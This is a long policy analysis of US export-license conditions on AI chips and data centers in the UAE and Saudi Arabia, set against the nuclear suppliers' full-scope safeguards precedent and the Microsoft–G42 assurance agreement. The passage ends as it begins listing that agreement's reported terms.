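# Safeguards as a condition of AI chip and data-center access: the Gulf deals and the nuclear precedent

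## AI chips, export licenses and the fear of havens

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic behind large AI models, and the United States controls who abroad may buy the best of them. Since November 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license to ship them to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries want very large numbers of these chips, and in exchange the US government and American companies have asked for security conditions, such as keeping Chinese customers out of the recipient's data centers. Microsoft agreed on such conditions with the Emirati company G42 in 2024, and the US government sought them from both Gulf states in 2025. In July 2026, BIS lifted the license requirement for a list of named recipients in the UAE.

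Exporters have put conditions on dangerous technology before. Nuclear exporters came to require that buying states accept full-scope safeguards, which are international inspections of all their nuclear material and activities. Whether conditions on chips can bind a state in the same way without a treaty depends first on how the chips and the licenses work.

### Why the chips matter and why US law follows them

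As of mid-2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of comparison, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single H100 would need some 16,000 years for that run. A hundred thousand would need about two months if they never idled, and longer in practice because they idle a good deal. Developers also need chips to run experiments and to serve finished models to customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explains.

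Data centers have grown to match. The largest at the time held the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months. By mid-2026, the largest held the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. It draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

Few firms can supply a buyer on that scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks five major vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All but Huawei are American. But Dent and Rumley (2024), in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, cite estimates that the United States manufactures only about 10 percent of the world's chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced ones.

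A chip can travel from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi without entering the United States and still be subject to US export controls under the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends those controls to certain goods made abroad from controlled American technology or software, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The controls continue after delivery, so re-exporting a chip to another country, or handing it to another company in the same country, can require a separate license.

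BIS defines the controlled chips by performance. Its main measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) puts data-center chips that score 4,800 or more in the most tightly controlled class. An H100, at about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores around 16,000. Smaller chips that score at least 1,600 also qualify if their performance is high enough for their area, because a buyer could otherwise avoid the limit by connecting many weaker chips.

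### How an export license works

The exporter applies through an online system. BIS's *Part 750*, the section of the export regulations on licensing, gives BIS nine days from registering the application to approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, send it back or refer it to other departments. BIS considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence on them. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can all review the application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the legal basis, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection.

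If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a review board that the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and finally to the President. BIS must resolve every application or send it to the President within 90 days.

A review can take longer than that deadline suggests, because the clock can stop while the applicant negotiates conditions, US officials check the buyer, or the State Department asks a foreign government for assurances about how it will use the goods. A contested license for the Gulf can easily involve all three.

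An approved license covers only the items, quantity, value, end use and parties it names, and normally lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, which the exporter must pass on in writing to the foreign parties they apply to. The exporter must also collect written acknowledgments if the license requires them. Some conditions require regular reports. Under BIS enforcement rules, failing to file a required report or keep a required record is itself a violation, even if no chips have been diverted.

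BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, halt a shipment and order the return of goods in transit. This is a serious threat to a buyer still waiting on most of its order, but it weakens as the chips arrive, because Part 750 contains no procedure for recovering equipment already running in a data center.

Another clause of the same regulation is important to what happened later in the UAE. Once an item no longer needs a license, the exporter and the foreign recipient are no longer bound by the old license's conditions. BIS can still punish earlier violations, and the general export rules still apply to any resale.

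### Country groups and the 2023 requirement

Whether a shipment needs a license depends partly on where it is going. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can be in several at once. Group A is mostly partners in the international export control arrangements. Exports to countries in group B can qualify for some exemptions from licensing. Group D is for countries of concern, with a column for each kind of concern: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

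BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed the UAE and Saudi Arabia in country groups D:3 and D:4, years before anyone connected those groups with AI. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China and Macau. A year later it extended the license requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in the favored groups A:5 or A:6. The extension took effect on November 17, 2023, and the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* used the UAE as its example of a newly covered country.

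BIS's stated reason was to stop China from getting chips through third countries. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers outside China. For destinations outside D:5 and Macau, including the Gulf states, the 2023 policy was to presume approval. BIS would presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another D:5 country.

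From 2023, every large shipment of AI chips to the Gulf needed a US export license, so officials could ask for something in return before granting one. Somewhat oddly, this requirement came about through a column in the export rules meant for missile proliferation. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Emirati officials said they accepted the security case for export controls but were frustrated by their country's classification.

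In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. It left the text on the books, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out, and the confusion lasted a year. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license for these chips wherever it takes delivery. The UAE has since moved to country group A:5, while BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* still lists Saudi Arabia in group D.

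### Would-be havens and two separate worries

A haven, in the sense used here, is a state outside an agreement on frontier AI to which restricted development or use could move. Without such an agreement in force, the Gulf states are at most would-be havens. They are plausible ones, though. CSIS lists abundant energy and rapid construction among the UAE's attractions, and Emirati strategists told its researchers that they want AI to supply 20 percent of non-oil GDP by 2031. The money and the ambition run through a small set of companies:

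- **G42** is the UAE's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser.
- **Core42** is G42's cloud computing unit.
- **Khazna** is G42's data-center subsidiary.
- **MGX** is an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala helped to found in 2024.
- **Humain** is an AI company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs.
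- **Microsoft** holds a minority stake and a board seat in G42 and runs its own cloud service inside G42's data centers.

One American concern about these buyers is what they might build themselves. The UAE released its own language model, Falcon, in 2023, and Saudi Arabia plans to train national models. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, uses the term "norm divergence" for the possibility that local practice on data, transparency and military use drifts away from American expectations even if no technology leaks. CSIS cites reporting that the Emirati firm DarkMatter took part in covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists, and that G42 absorbed much of the firm after 2019. CSIS also warns that if AI reaches human-level ability, the United States may regret having moved too much of its advantage offshore.

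The other question is what a third party, above all China, might obtain through the recipient. Chavez calls this leakage. It can happen by diversion, when someone physically moves chips to an unauthorized user or place, or by remote access, when a customer in another country uses the chips over a network without moving them. Someone can also obtain a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up. Controls built around shipments are poorly suited to remote access, because counting the chips in a building does not reveal who is using them.

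BIS designed its rules mainly to prevent leakage. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned that it might add foreign firms to the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign parties, if they trained certain models for Chinese companies, such as models that could support weapons of mass destruction. A firm could be listed even if it had broken no export rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* summarizes the warning. Such measures do little to limit what the recipient itself does with the chips. A Gulf data center could refuse every Chinese customer, keep every chip in its rack and still train a frontier model that an international agreement would forbid. This case matters more for the question of havens, and it is arguably the one that the Gulf conditions address least.

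### Three instruments, none of them a treaty

The US government and US companies have written conditions into three kinds of document: export licenses, a contract between companies, and framework deals. A license condition belongs to a particular export license. The contract is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement of 2024 (here, the assurance agreement). Despite its name, it is between Microsoft and G42, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. A framework deal is a political agreement between governments that sets the terms for later licenses. The main example is the US–UAE arrangement of May 2025.

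| Instrument | Who is bound | Who can enforce it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| License condition | The exporter, and foreign parties to whom the exporter passes the condition | BIS, by penalties or by revoking the license | The general rules; usually not the individual license |
| Contract between companies | Microsoft and G42 | Either company, through arbitration in London and financial penalties | Company statements and press reports; not the text |
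| Framework deal | The two governments, politically | No court; Washington can hold back licenses | Announcements and broad aims; few detailed conditions |

The common phrase "Gulf AI deals" understates these differences. Only the license gives a US agency direct legal power, which it exercises mainly through the exporter. The contract gives Microsoft a remedy outside the Emirati courts, but Chavez reads it as covering only the parts of G42's business that run on Microsoft-operated systems. A framework deal applies to the state itself, as a policy on havens would need to, but it depends on political will on both sides.

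Neither country has ratified any of these as a treaty, and the United States can change course quickly. BIS put its July 2026 rule for the UAE into effect without first asking for public comment, under an exemption cited in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

### Timeline

- **November 17, 2023:** The license requirement for advanced AI chips takes effect for the UAE and Saudi Arabia.
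- **December 2023:** G42's chief executive says publicly that the company cannot work with both American and Chinese partners.
- **April 2024:** Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42, under the assurance agreement.
- **September 2024:** Washington approves chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE.
- **September 2024:** BIS opens a program to pre-approve foreign data centers.
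- **January 2025:** The Diffusion Rule introduces a worldwide license requirement.
- **May 13, 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- **May 2025:** The United States and the UAE agree on an AI framework, and Saudi Arabia launches Humain.
- **November 2025:** The United States and Saudi Arabia sign an AI partnership, and the Commerce Department authorizes chip exports to G42 and Humain.
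- **May 31, 2026:** BIS confirms that Chinese-headquartered buyers need a license anywhere in the world.
- **July 10, 2026:** BIS moves the UAE to group A:5 and publishes its approved list, with G42 and Core42 on it until April 6, 2027.
- **August 2026:** Saudi Arabia remains in group D.

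## How nuclear suppliers made full safeguards a condition of sale

Nuclear exporters have asked for inspection of the goods they sell since the 1950s. They did not agree until 1992 that a buyer must also open the plants it built for itself to inspection.

The suppliers were closing a gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which let a state outside the treaty import a reactor on easier terms than a state inside it. A member without nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out. A state that never joined has no such duty, and treaty members may still sell to it as long as the nuclear material they supply, or that their equipment processes or produces, is inspected.

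A state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might have one imported reactor and one it built itself. Under item-specific safeguards, inspectors count the fuel that enters the imported reactor and the spent fuel that leaves it, but they have no right to enter the other reactor. The state can therefore extract plutonium from the second reactor's spent fuel (a process called reprocessing) and build a bomb without breaking any promise about the imported one.

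Importing an inspected reactor can even help a state's weapons program. Suppose each reactor needs 100 tonnes of uranium a year and the state mines only 100, enough to run one reactor. If a foreign supplier fuels the imported reactor, the state can use all its own uranium in an uninspected reactor for the weapons program, and the inspectors' accounts will still balance.

The first common terms of sale left this gap open. In 1971 some treaty members set up the Zangger Committee, named after its Swiss chairman, to work out which goods the treaty covered. The committee drew up a "trigger list" of materials and equipment whose export triggers inspection. As Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, recounts, it also agreed in 1974 on three conditions for selling these goods to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty:

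1. The buyer promises not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion.
2. The buyer puts the goods, and any trigger-list material it produces with them, under IAEA safeguards.
3. The buyer re-exports the goods only to a country that accepts the same two terms.

### India's test and the suppliers' first attempt

India exploded a nuclear device on May 18, 1974, about two months before the committee settled those terms. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based largely on British archives, notes that CIRUS had no safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed. Item-specific safeguards would have covered this reactor, but Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to go further and require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities.

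The suppliers needed France, a major exporter that had not joined the NPT and would not sit on a committee tied to it. So the United States invited France, Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, Canada and Japan to separate talks, which began in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The seven suppliers quickly agreed on several points. Buyers would physically protect nuclear material and would not use imported plants to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. Suppliers would show restraint in selling plants for enrichment or reprocessing, the two technologies that yield bomb material. None of the seven objected to inspecting exported items, but they disagreed over whether inspections should also cover the rest of the buyer's nuclear program.

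Before a meeting in September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favor of full-scope safeguards and two more that would agree if France did. France refused. It considered linking exports to the NPT discriminatory, and its officials did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western body that restricted trade with the communist bloc.

British officials also explored an indirect route, which they called "contamination". Any plant that handled inspected material would come under inspection, so coverage would spread through a country's program as the material moved. US officials thought the French would dislike this almost as much, and hoped it might push them toward a compromise in which only buyers of the most sensitive technology had to accept full coverage. Neither idea was adopted. The guidelines the IAEA published for fifteen governments in February 1978 applied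 to sales to every non-nuclear-weapon state, but still required safeguards only on the exported goods and what came from them.

Stewart attributes the failure mainly to France. The Carter administration also contributed because it cared most about reprocessing and moved the discussion into a separate international study. Strulak, who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, blames the commercial interests of "some" suppliers for the inactivity that followed. The dates suggest both are right. Canada adopted the full-scope condition alone in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978. Japan waited until 1989 and Germany until 1990, so France was not the only large exporter still selling on the old terms.

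The group did not meet again for more than thirteen years, and Pakistan's weapons program benefited. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters. These are ordinary industrial devices, but one high-frequency type can drive uranium centrifuges. The suppliers' list did not include inverters. With no forum to raise the problem, Britain decided in 1978 to impose its own export control and approached eleven other governments separately, but Pakistan had working centrifuges that same year.

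### The US condition of 1978

The United States wrote the full-scope condition into law with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Before any major nuclear trade with the United States, a country must conclude a 123 agreement, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets the terms. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington advocacy and research group, lists nine criteria for these agreements. A partner without nuclear weapons must have full-scope safeguards. American goods must stay under safeguards permanently, and the partner needs US consent to enrich or reprocess American material. If the partner tests a nuclear device with supplied material or violates its IAEA agreement, the United States can demand the goods back.

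The president can exempt an agreement from any of these criteria, but Congress must then vote to approve it. An agreement that meets all nine takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution to block it, which the president can veto. The difference between these two procedures would matter a great deal for India and Saudi Arabia.

### What the suppliers agreed in Warsaw

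After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons program. Members of the suppliers' group had sold much of the equipment for it. By March 1991, France had indicated that it was ready to accept the full-scope condition and was reconsidering the NPT, which it joined in August 1992. Once France joined, every member of the group would be a party to the treaty, so the condition would not disrupt trade among them.

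Iraq's case complicated the argument for the condition, though, because Iraq was already an NPT member with full-scope safeguards. Its secret sites escaped inspection because it had never declared them. The suppliers responded with a new control list of some 65 dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. IAEA members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement that lets inspectors visit more kinds of site at short notice and follow up signs of undeclared work.

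The full-scope condition dates from a meeting in Warsaw that ended on April 3, 1992. The statement by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) requires full-scope safeguards for "all significant, new nuclear exports" to non-nuclear-weapon states. Twenty-seven states agreed to it: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Russia and 22 other European countries. China, India, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were not members of the group.

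Under the treaty, a non-nuclear-weapon state is any state except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, so India counted as one despite its test. The word "new" exempted existing contracts, although British officials recorded a presumption, in a note that Stewart quotes, that suppliers would bring these into line as soon as possible. The statement does not define "significant". In 1993 the group added the condition to its guidelines for trigger-list exports.

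The safeguards must cover "all current and future nuclear activities". Without the word "future", a buyer could open its existing plants to inspectors, take delivery of a reactor and then build something new without inspection. The statement's one exception lets a supplier send items essential to the safe operation of an existing facility to a state without full-scope safeguards, if the facility itself is under inspection.

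The guidelines are not a treaty, so each supplier applies them through its own export laws, and no court can make it do so. The decision also imposes no duty on a state that isn't buying. But every seller requires a state that wants a reactor to sign an agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear activities, report its nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check the reports. That agreement is binding under international law and remains so after delivery.

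A state can therefore refuse to join the NPT and still end up with much the same inspection duties as a member. The condition of supply gives it a reason to accept those duties, but the duties themselves come from a binding agreement it signs with an international agency.

### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had all run uninspected plants outside the NPT, and all three had opened them to the IAEA, or agreed to, by the end of 1991. The suppliers' Warsaw decision came too late to explain this. Argentina and Brazil jointly renounced nuclear explosives in November 1990. In 1991 they created a shared inspection agency, and that December they signed a full-scope safeguards agreement with it and the IAEA, years before either joined the NPT. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 after dismantling six bombs.

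Domestic and regional changes explain more. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the two rivals had begun visiting each other's nuclear sites. South Africa's government was moving to end apartheid and the country's isolation, while the war in Angola and the Cold War were ending.

Conditions imposed by single suppliers may still have helped. The United States had been refusing nuclear fuel to South Africa, and Germany, a major supplier to both Argentina and Brazil, adopted the full-scope condition in the year the two countries made their joint declaration. Access to foreign technology gave a government that already wanted to open its program a good reason to do it soon. But the three cases offer little evidence that a supply condition can make a determined government give up a bomb.

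### Tarapur, Pakistan and the exception for India

India never accepted full-scope safeguards. Its power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, had two American-built reactors under item-specific safeguards, and the United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel them for thirty years. The 1978 law also applied to that agreement, after a grace period. President Carter approved two last shipments in 1980, and an attempt in the Senate to block them failed by two votes.

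In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, which it did until the original agreement expired in 1993. China, which had not yet joined the suppliers' group, sent fuel in the mid-1990s, and Russia followed in 2001. Russia invoked the Warsaw exception for safety, arguing that the reactors could not run safely without fresh fuel. Most of the group rejected this argument because it would justify any fuel shipment. Russia delivered the fuel anyway and sent more in 2006.

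Russia also agreed to build new reactors for India, and defended the sale by citing a 1988 agreement that predated the Warsaw meeting. China used a similar argument in Pakistan. It had already agreed to build two reactors at Chashma when it joined the group in 2004, and it said that further units there were part of its earlier commitments. Other members disputed this claim. Beyond those two reactors, China has built four more in Pakistan, two of them at Karachi, and has begun another. The IAEA inspects these reactors under item-specific safeguards, but Pakistan's weapons plants remain closed to inspectors.

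In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group itself approved the largest departure from its full-scope condition by exempting India. India promised to separate its civilian and military plants, place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and sign an Additional Protocol. The US Congress had prepared for the exemption by passing the Hyde Act in 2006.

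Supporters argued that thirty years of refusal had not disarmed India and never would. India offered to put 14 of its 22 reactors operating or under construction under inspection, eight more than before. It had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology, and supporters thought it better for India to apply the group's export rules than to ignore them. The Bush administration also expected reactor sales, but according to the Arms Control Association, no US company has sold India a reactor since.

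Opponents argued that importing fuel for India's inspected reactors would leave more domestic uranium for the uninspected ones. India was then so short of uranium that its power reactors were running well below capacity. India would also decide whether each future reactor was civilian or military, so the exception gave up the "current and future" coverage that distinguished full-scope safeguards from the older kind. The exception was also unfair to states that had accepted full inspection to get the same goods.

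I'd

 say the opponents had the better of it on the condition itself, because after 2008 any state refusing full inspection could point to a precedent. The supporters' claim that more of India's reactors came under inspection is also true.

### Nuclear terms in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter limits than the NPT requires. The treaty allows members to enrich uranium under inspection, but the UAE agreed to have no enrichment or reprocessing on its territory. This commitment is in the US–UAE nuclear agreement, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). President Obama told Congress that no US partner had previously accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type. In return, the UAE got access to American reactors and technology, and a US promise to try to ensure a reliable supply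 of fuel.

IAEA safeguards must cover all nuclear activities in the UAE or under its control anywhere. The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports. If the IAEA ever stopped applying safeguards, the two governments would have to arrange an equivalent system that let the United States review plant designs and send its own inspectors.

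The agreement lasts 30 years, but the ban on enrichment and the other main duties continue for as long as the supplied goods remain in the country and are still usable. After a serious violation, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of its goods and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. It must pay fair market value for what it takes back, and should normally allow time to correct a violation that was not deliberate.

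These are strong terms, but the UAE had already renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a March 2008 policy paper. The agreement made that existing policy legally binding, which is easier than changing a policy. The United States also promised the UAE terms no less favorable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East.

Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the option to enrich uranium and refused the Additional Protocol, and talks with the United States stalled for more than a decade. In July 2026 the Trump administration signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that didn't require Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment or accept the Protocol. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership".

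The United States and Saudi Arabia will spend two years studying whether enriching uranium in Saudi Arabia makes sense. If they then agree in writing, enrichment could begin at up to 5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and a further study could lead to 20 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the two-year study concludes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another country.

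Saudi Arabia still has the full-scope safeguards that the NPT requires. In place of the Additional Protocol, a bilateral agreement gives the IAEA extra rights, such as inspections at 24 hours' notice. Much like item-specific safeguards, these rights apply only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States. The Arms Control Association objects that inspectors would apparently gain no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere.

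Defenders of the deal argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with fewer conditions. The Association replies that neither has done so despite their nuclear ties with the kingdom, and that both may prefer to sell the kingdom fuel. Since 2011, the suppliers' guidelines have called for an Additional Protocol, or an IAEA-approved interim arrangement such as a regional one, before any sale of enrichment technology. If the United States sets that condition aside, it will have a harder time holding Russia and China to it.

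Congress received the agreement on August 24, 2026. President Trump had declared that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, though the text contains no such condition. On October 15, two Democratic senators introduced a resolution to block the agreement (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported on December 1 that the two senators expected a vote within days and were unlikely to win. Two days later, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would take effect before the end of the month.

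If it does, the UAE could invoke the equal treatment it was promised and ask to reopen the terms it accepted seventeen years earlier.

### Five features of a condition of supply

The nuclear cases differ in five features worth checking in any condition of supply: what it covers, who inspects, whether suppliers all impose it, how long it lasts and what happens after a violation.

| Feature | Warsaw decision, 1992 | US–UAE agreement, 2009 | US–Saudi agreement, 2026 |
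|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All current and future nuclear activities | All nuclear activities, with no enrichment or reprocessing | Full-scope safeguards, with extra inspections only at sites of US cooperation; enrichment possible |
| Inspector | IAEA | IAEA, with an Additional Protocol; the United States as a fallback | IAEA, without an Additional Protocol |
| Unity of suppliers | 27 states, under nonbinding guidelines | One supplier, which promised equal terms within the region | One supplier, departing from the group's 2011 terms on enrichment |
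| Duration | No end date | 30 years; main duties last while supplied goods remain usable | 30 years; US law requires permanent safeguards on supplied goods |
| Penalty | None stated | End of cooperation, return of goods, termination | Return of goods after a nuclear test or safeguards violation, as US law requires |

Suppliers find it harder to stay united when they demand broader safeguards. The more a supplier demands, the more a buyer gains by finding another seller, and the more a rival seller gains by asking for less. An outside inspector eases the problem somewhat, because competing suppliers can rely on the same findings instead of trusting each other's accounts of their own customers.

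How long a supplier can enforce safeguards, and how much it can penalize a violation, depends on what the buyer still needs from it. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so its supplier keeps some leverage over the buyer for decades. A seller of AI chips does not have this leverage in the same form. Even the need for fuel gave suppliers little leverage at Tarapur, where India replaced its fuel supplier three times.

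## Binding a company by contract: Microsoft and G42

Nuclear suppliers can consult the IAEA's findings about a buyer, but no inspectorate had examined G42 when it sought American AI chips in 2023. US officials therefore judged the company on intelligence, its business ties and its promises. They disagreed about what they found, but eventually let Microsoft receive the first chips, run them inside G42's data centers and hold G42 to a contract.

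### What US officials knew about G42

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centers. US officials feared that G42 could become a conduit to China, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. The CIA had written a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Asked about the article at a conference in Abu Dhabi that week, Xiao said he hadn't finished reading it (Fortune, 2023).

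In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 affiliates on the Entity List, which would have restricted their access to American technology. In the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), he wrote that Xiao ran or had ties to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that developed dual-use technology and supported China's military and its human rights abuses. Xiao had held senior posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the surveillance firm DarkMatter, and was executive director of its Beijing branch. G42 also worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics company whose subsidiaries BIS had put on the Entity List in March 2023.

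Gallagher attributed the claim about Xiao's network to documents the committee had reviewed, but he did not reproduce them. Some of the other evidence is thin. For instance, in its letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited as a warning sign that the founder of one of G42's research partners had lectured at conferences with a Chinese scientist. G42 replied that it had partners around the world, including some Chinese companies, and that this was standard in the industry, SpaceWar reported.

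The most serious allegation came later, in the Financial Times' *China upgraded missiles using UAE technology, Biden spies said* (2025). US intelligence agencies reportedly learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. The technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. US officials believed the longer range would give Chinese pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

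The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not establish whether G42 knew of the military use. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* notes that the UAE may not have broken any law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wanted the government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE over the report, but its *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) called G42's involvement unconfirmed. If the report is accurate, the administration that received this intelligence in 2022 still licensed chips for G42's data centers two years later.

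### The CIA officer who assessed the company

US officials discussed blacklisting G42 but decided to try persuasion first. The Wall Street Journal's *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E.* (July 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American super-technologies* summarizes that article at length.

In spring 2023, Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Sheikh Tahnoun that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. That June, US officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had cut ties with its Chinese partners, and he accepted them. Estevez later concluded that G42 was complying, but others in the administration doubted it, and the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment.

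The agency sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover. He collected information about G42 and, for more than six months, told Sheikh Tahnoun what the company needed to change. When intelligence contradicted one of Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told G42 or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared. Gannon then reported to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other senior officials.

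This worked better for getting G42 to change than for judging it. A company that learns which of its Chinese ties the CIA has found can end those and keep any others. The published accounts don't show that G42 did this, but a problem that disappears after a hint is poor evidence either way. The officials who received the findings were also divided. Those on the National Security Council who favored the UAE distrusted the CIA's analysts, so they called Gannon for his personal opinion and gave him messages to pass to the sheikh. Gannon has since left the agency and works as a consultant to American businesspeople in the Emirates.

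The Chinese state newspaper Global Times took the same article as proof that the security concerns were a pretext. Its commentary *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026) argues that American intelligence found nothing beyond ordinary trade, and that G42 got its chips by replacing Chinese equipment with Cisco's. The first claim conflicts with Nasha Niva's summary, in which the CIA found facts that contradicted Xiao's assurances.

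### The deal of April 2024

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the two companies planned to sell cloud and AI services together across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. In the same announcement, Microsoft described the assurance agreement as a binding promise to the U.S. and UAE governments that the partnership would be secure.

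According to FDD, the Biden administration would not let Microsoft invest until G42 made several concessions. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, later welcomed the deal because it gave the region an alternative to Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment in UAE AI champion G42*). The Jerusalem Post notes that supporters of the deal also argued that shutting the UAE out of American technology would push it toward China.

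Moving G42 to Azure gave the United States more control than Microsoft's seat on G42's board did. A company that buys a chip can run whatever it likes on it. Under the cloud arrangement, G42 owns the building and Microsoft operates the computers inside it, so G42 and its customers use the chips through accounts that Microsoft can suspend. Microsoft therefore keeps some control after the chips are delivered, somewhat as a fuel supplier does over a reactor. That control is limited because the UAE controls the site and the electricity, and Microsoft could not easily remove the chips if relations broke down.

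Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that a second phase might include exporting model weights. No US regulation then restricted such exports, so the contract might have been the only control on them. The contract was also not backed by an agreement between the US and UAE governments on transferring sensitive technology, according to the Reuters interview, which appears in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024).

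Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses while drafting the agreement, and had changed the text in response. Both statements can be true, but a company's consultations are a weak substitute for a briefing from the government whose security is at stake.

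### The reported terms, one by one

The text of the assurance agreement is secret. In a 2025 account of its Emirati investments, Microsoft wrote that both companies must meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. Company executives and press reports have described more specific terms.

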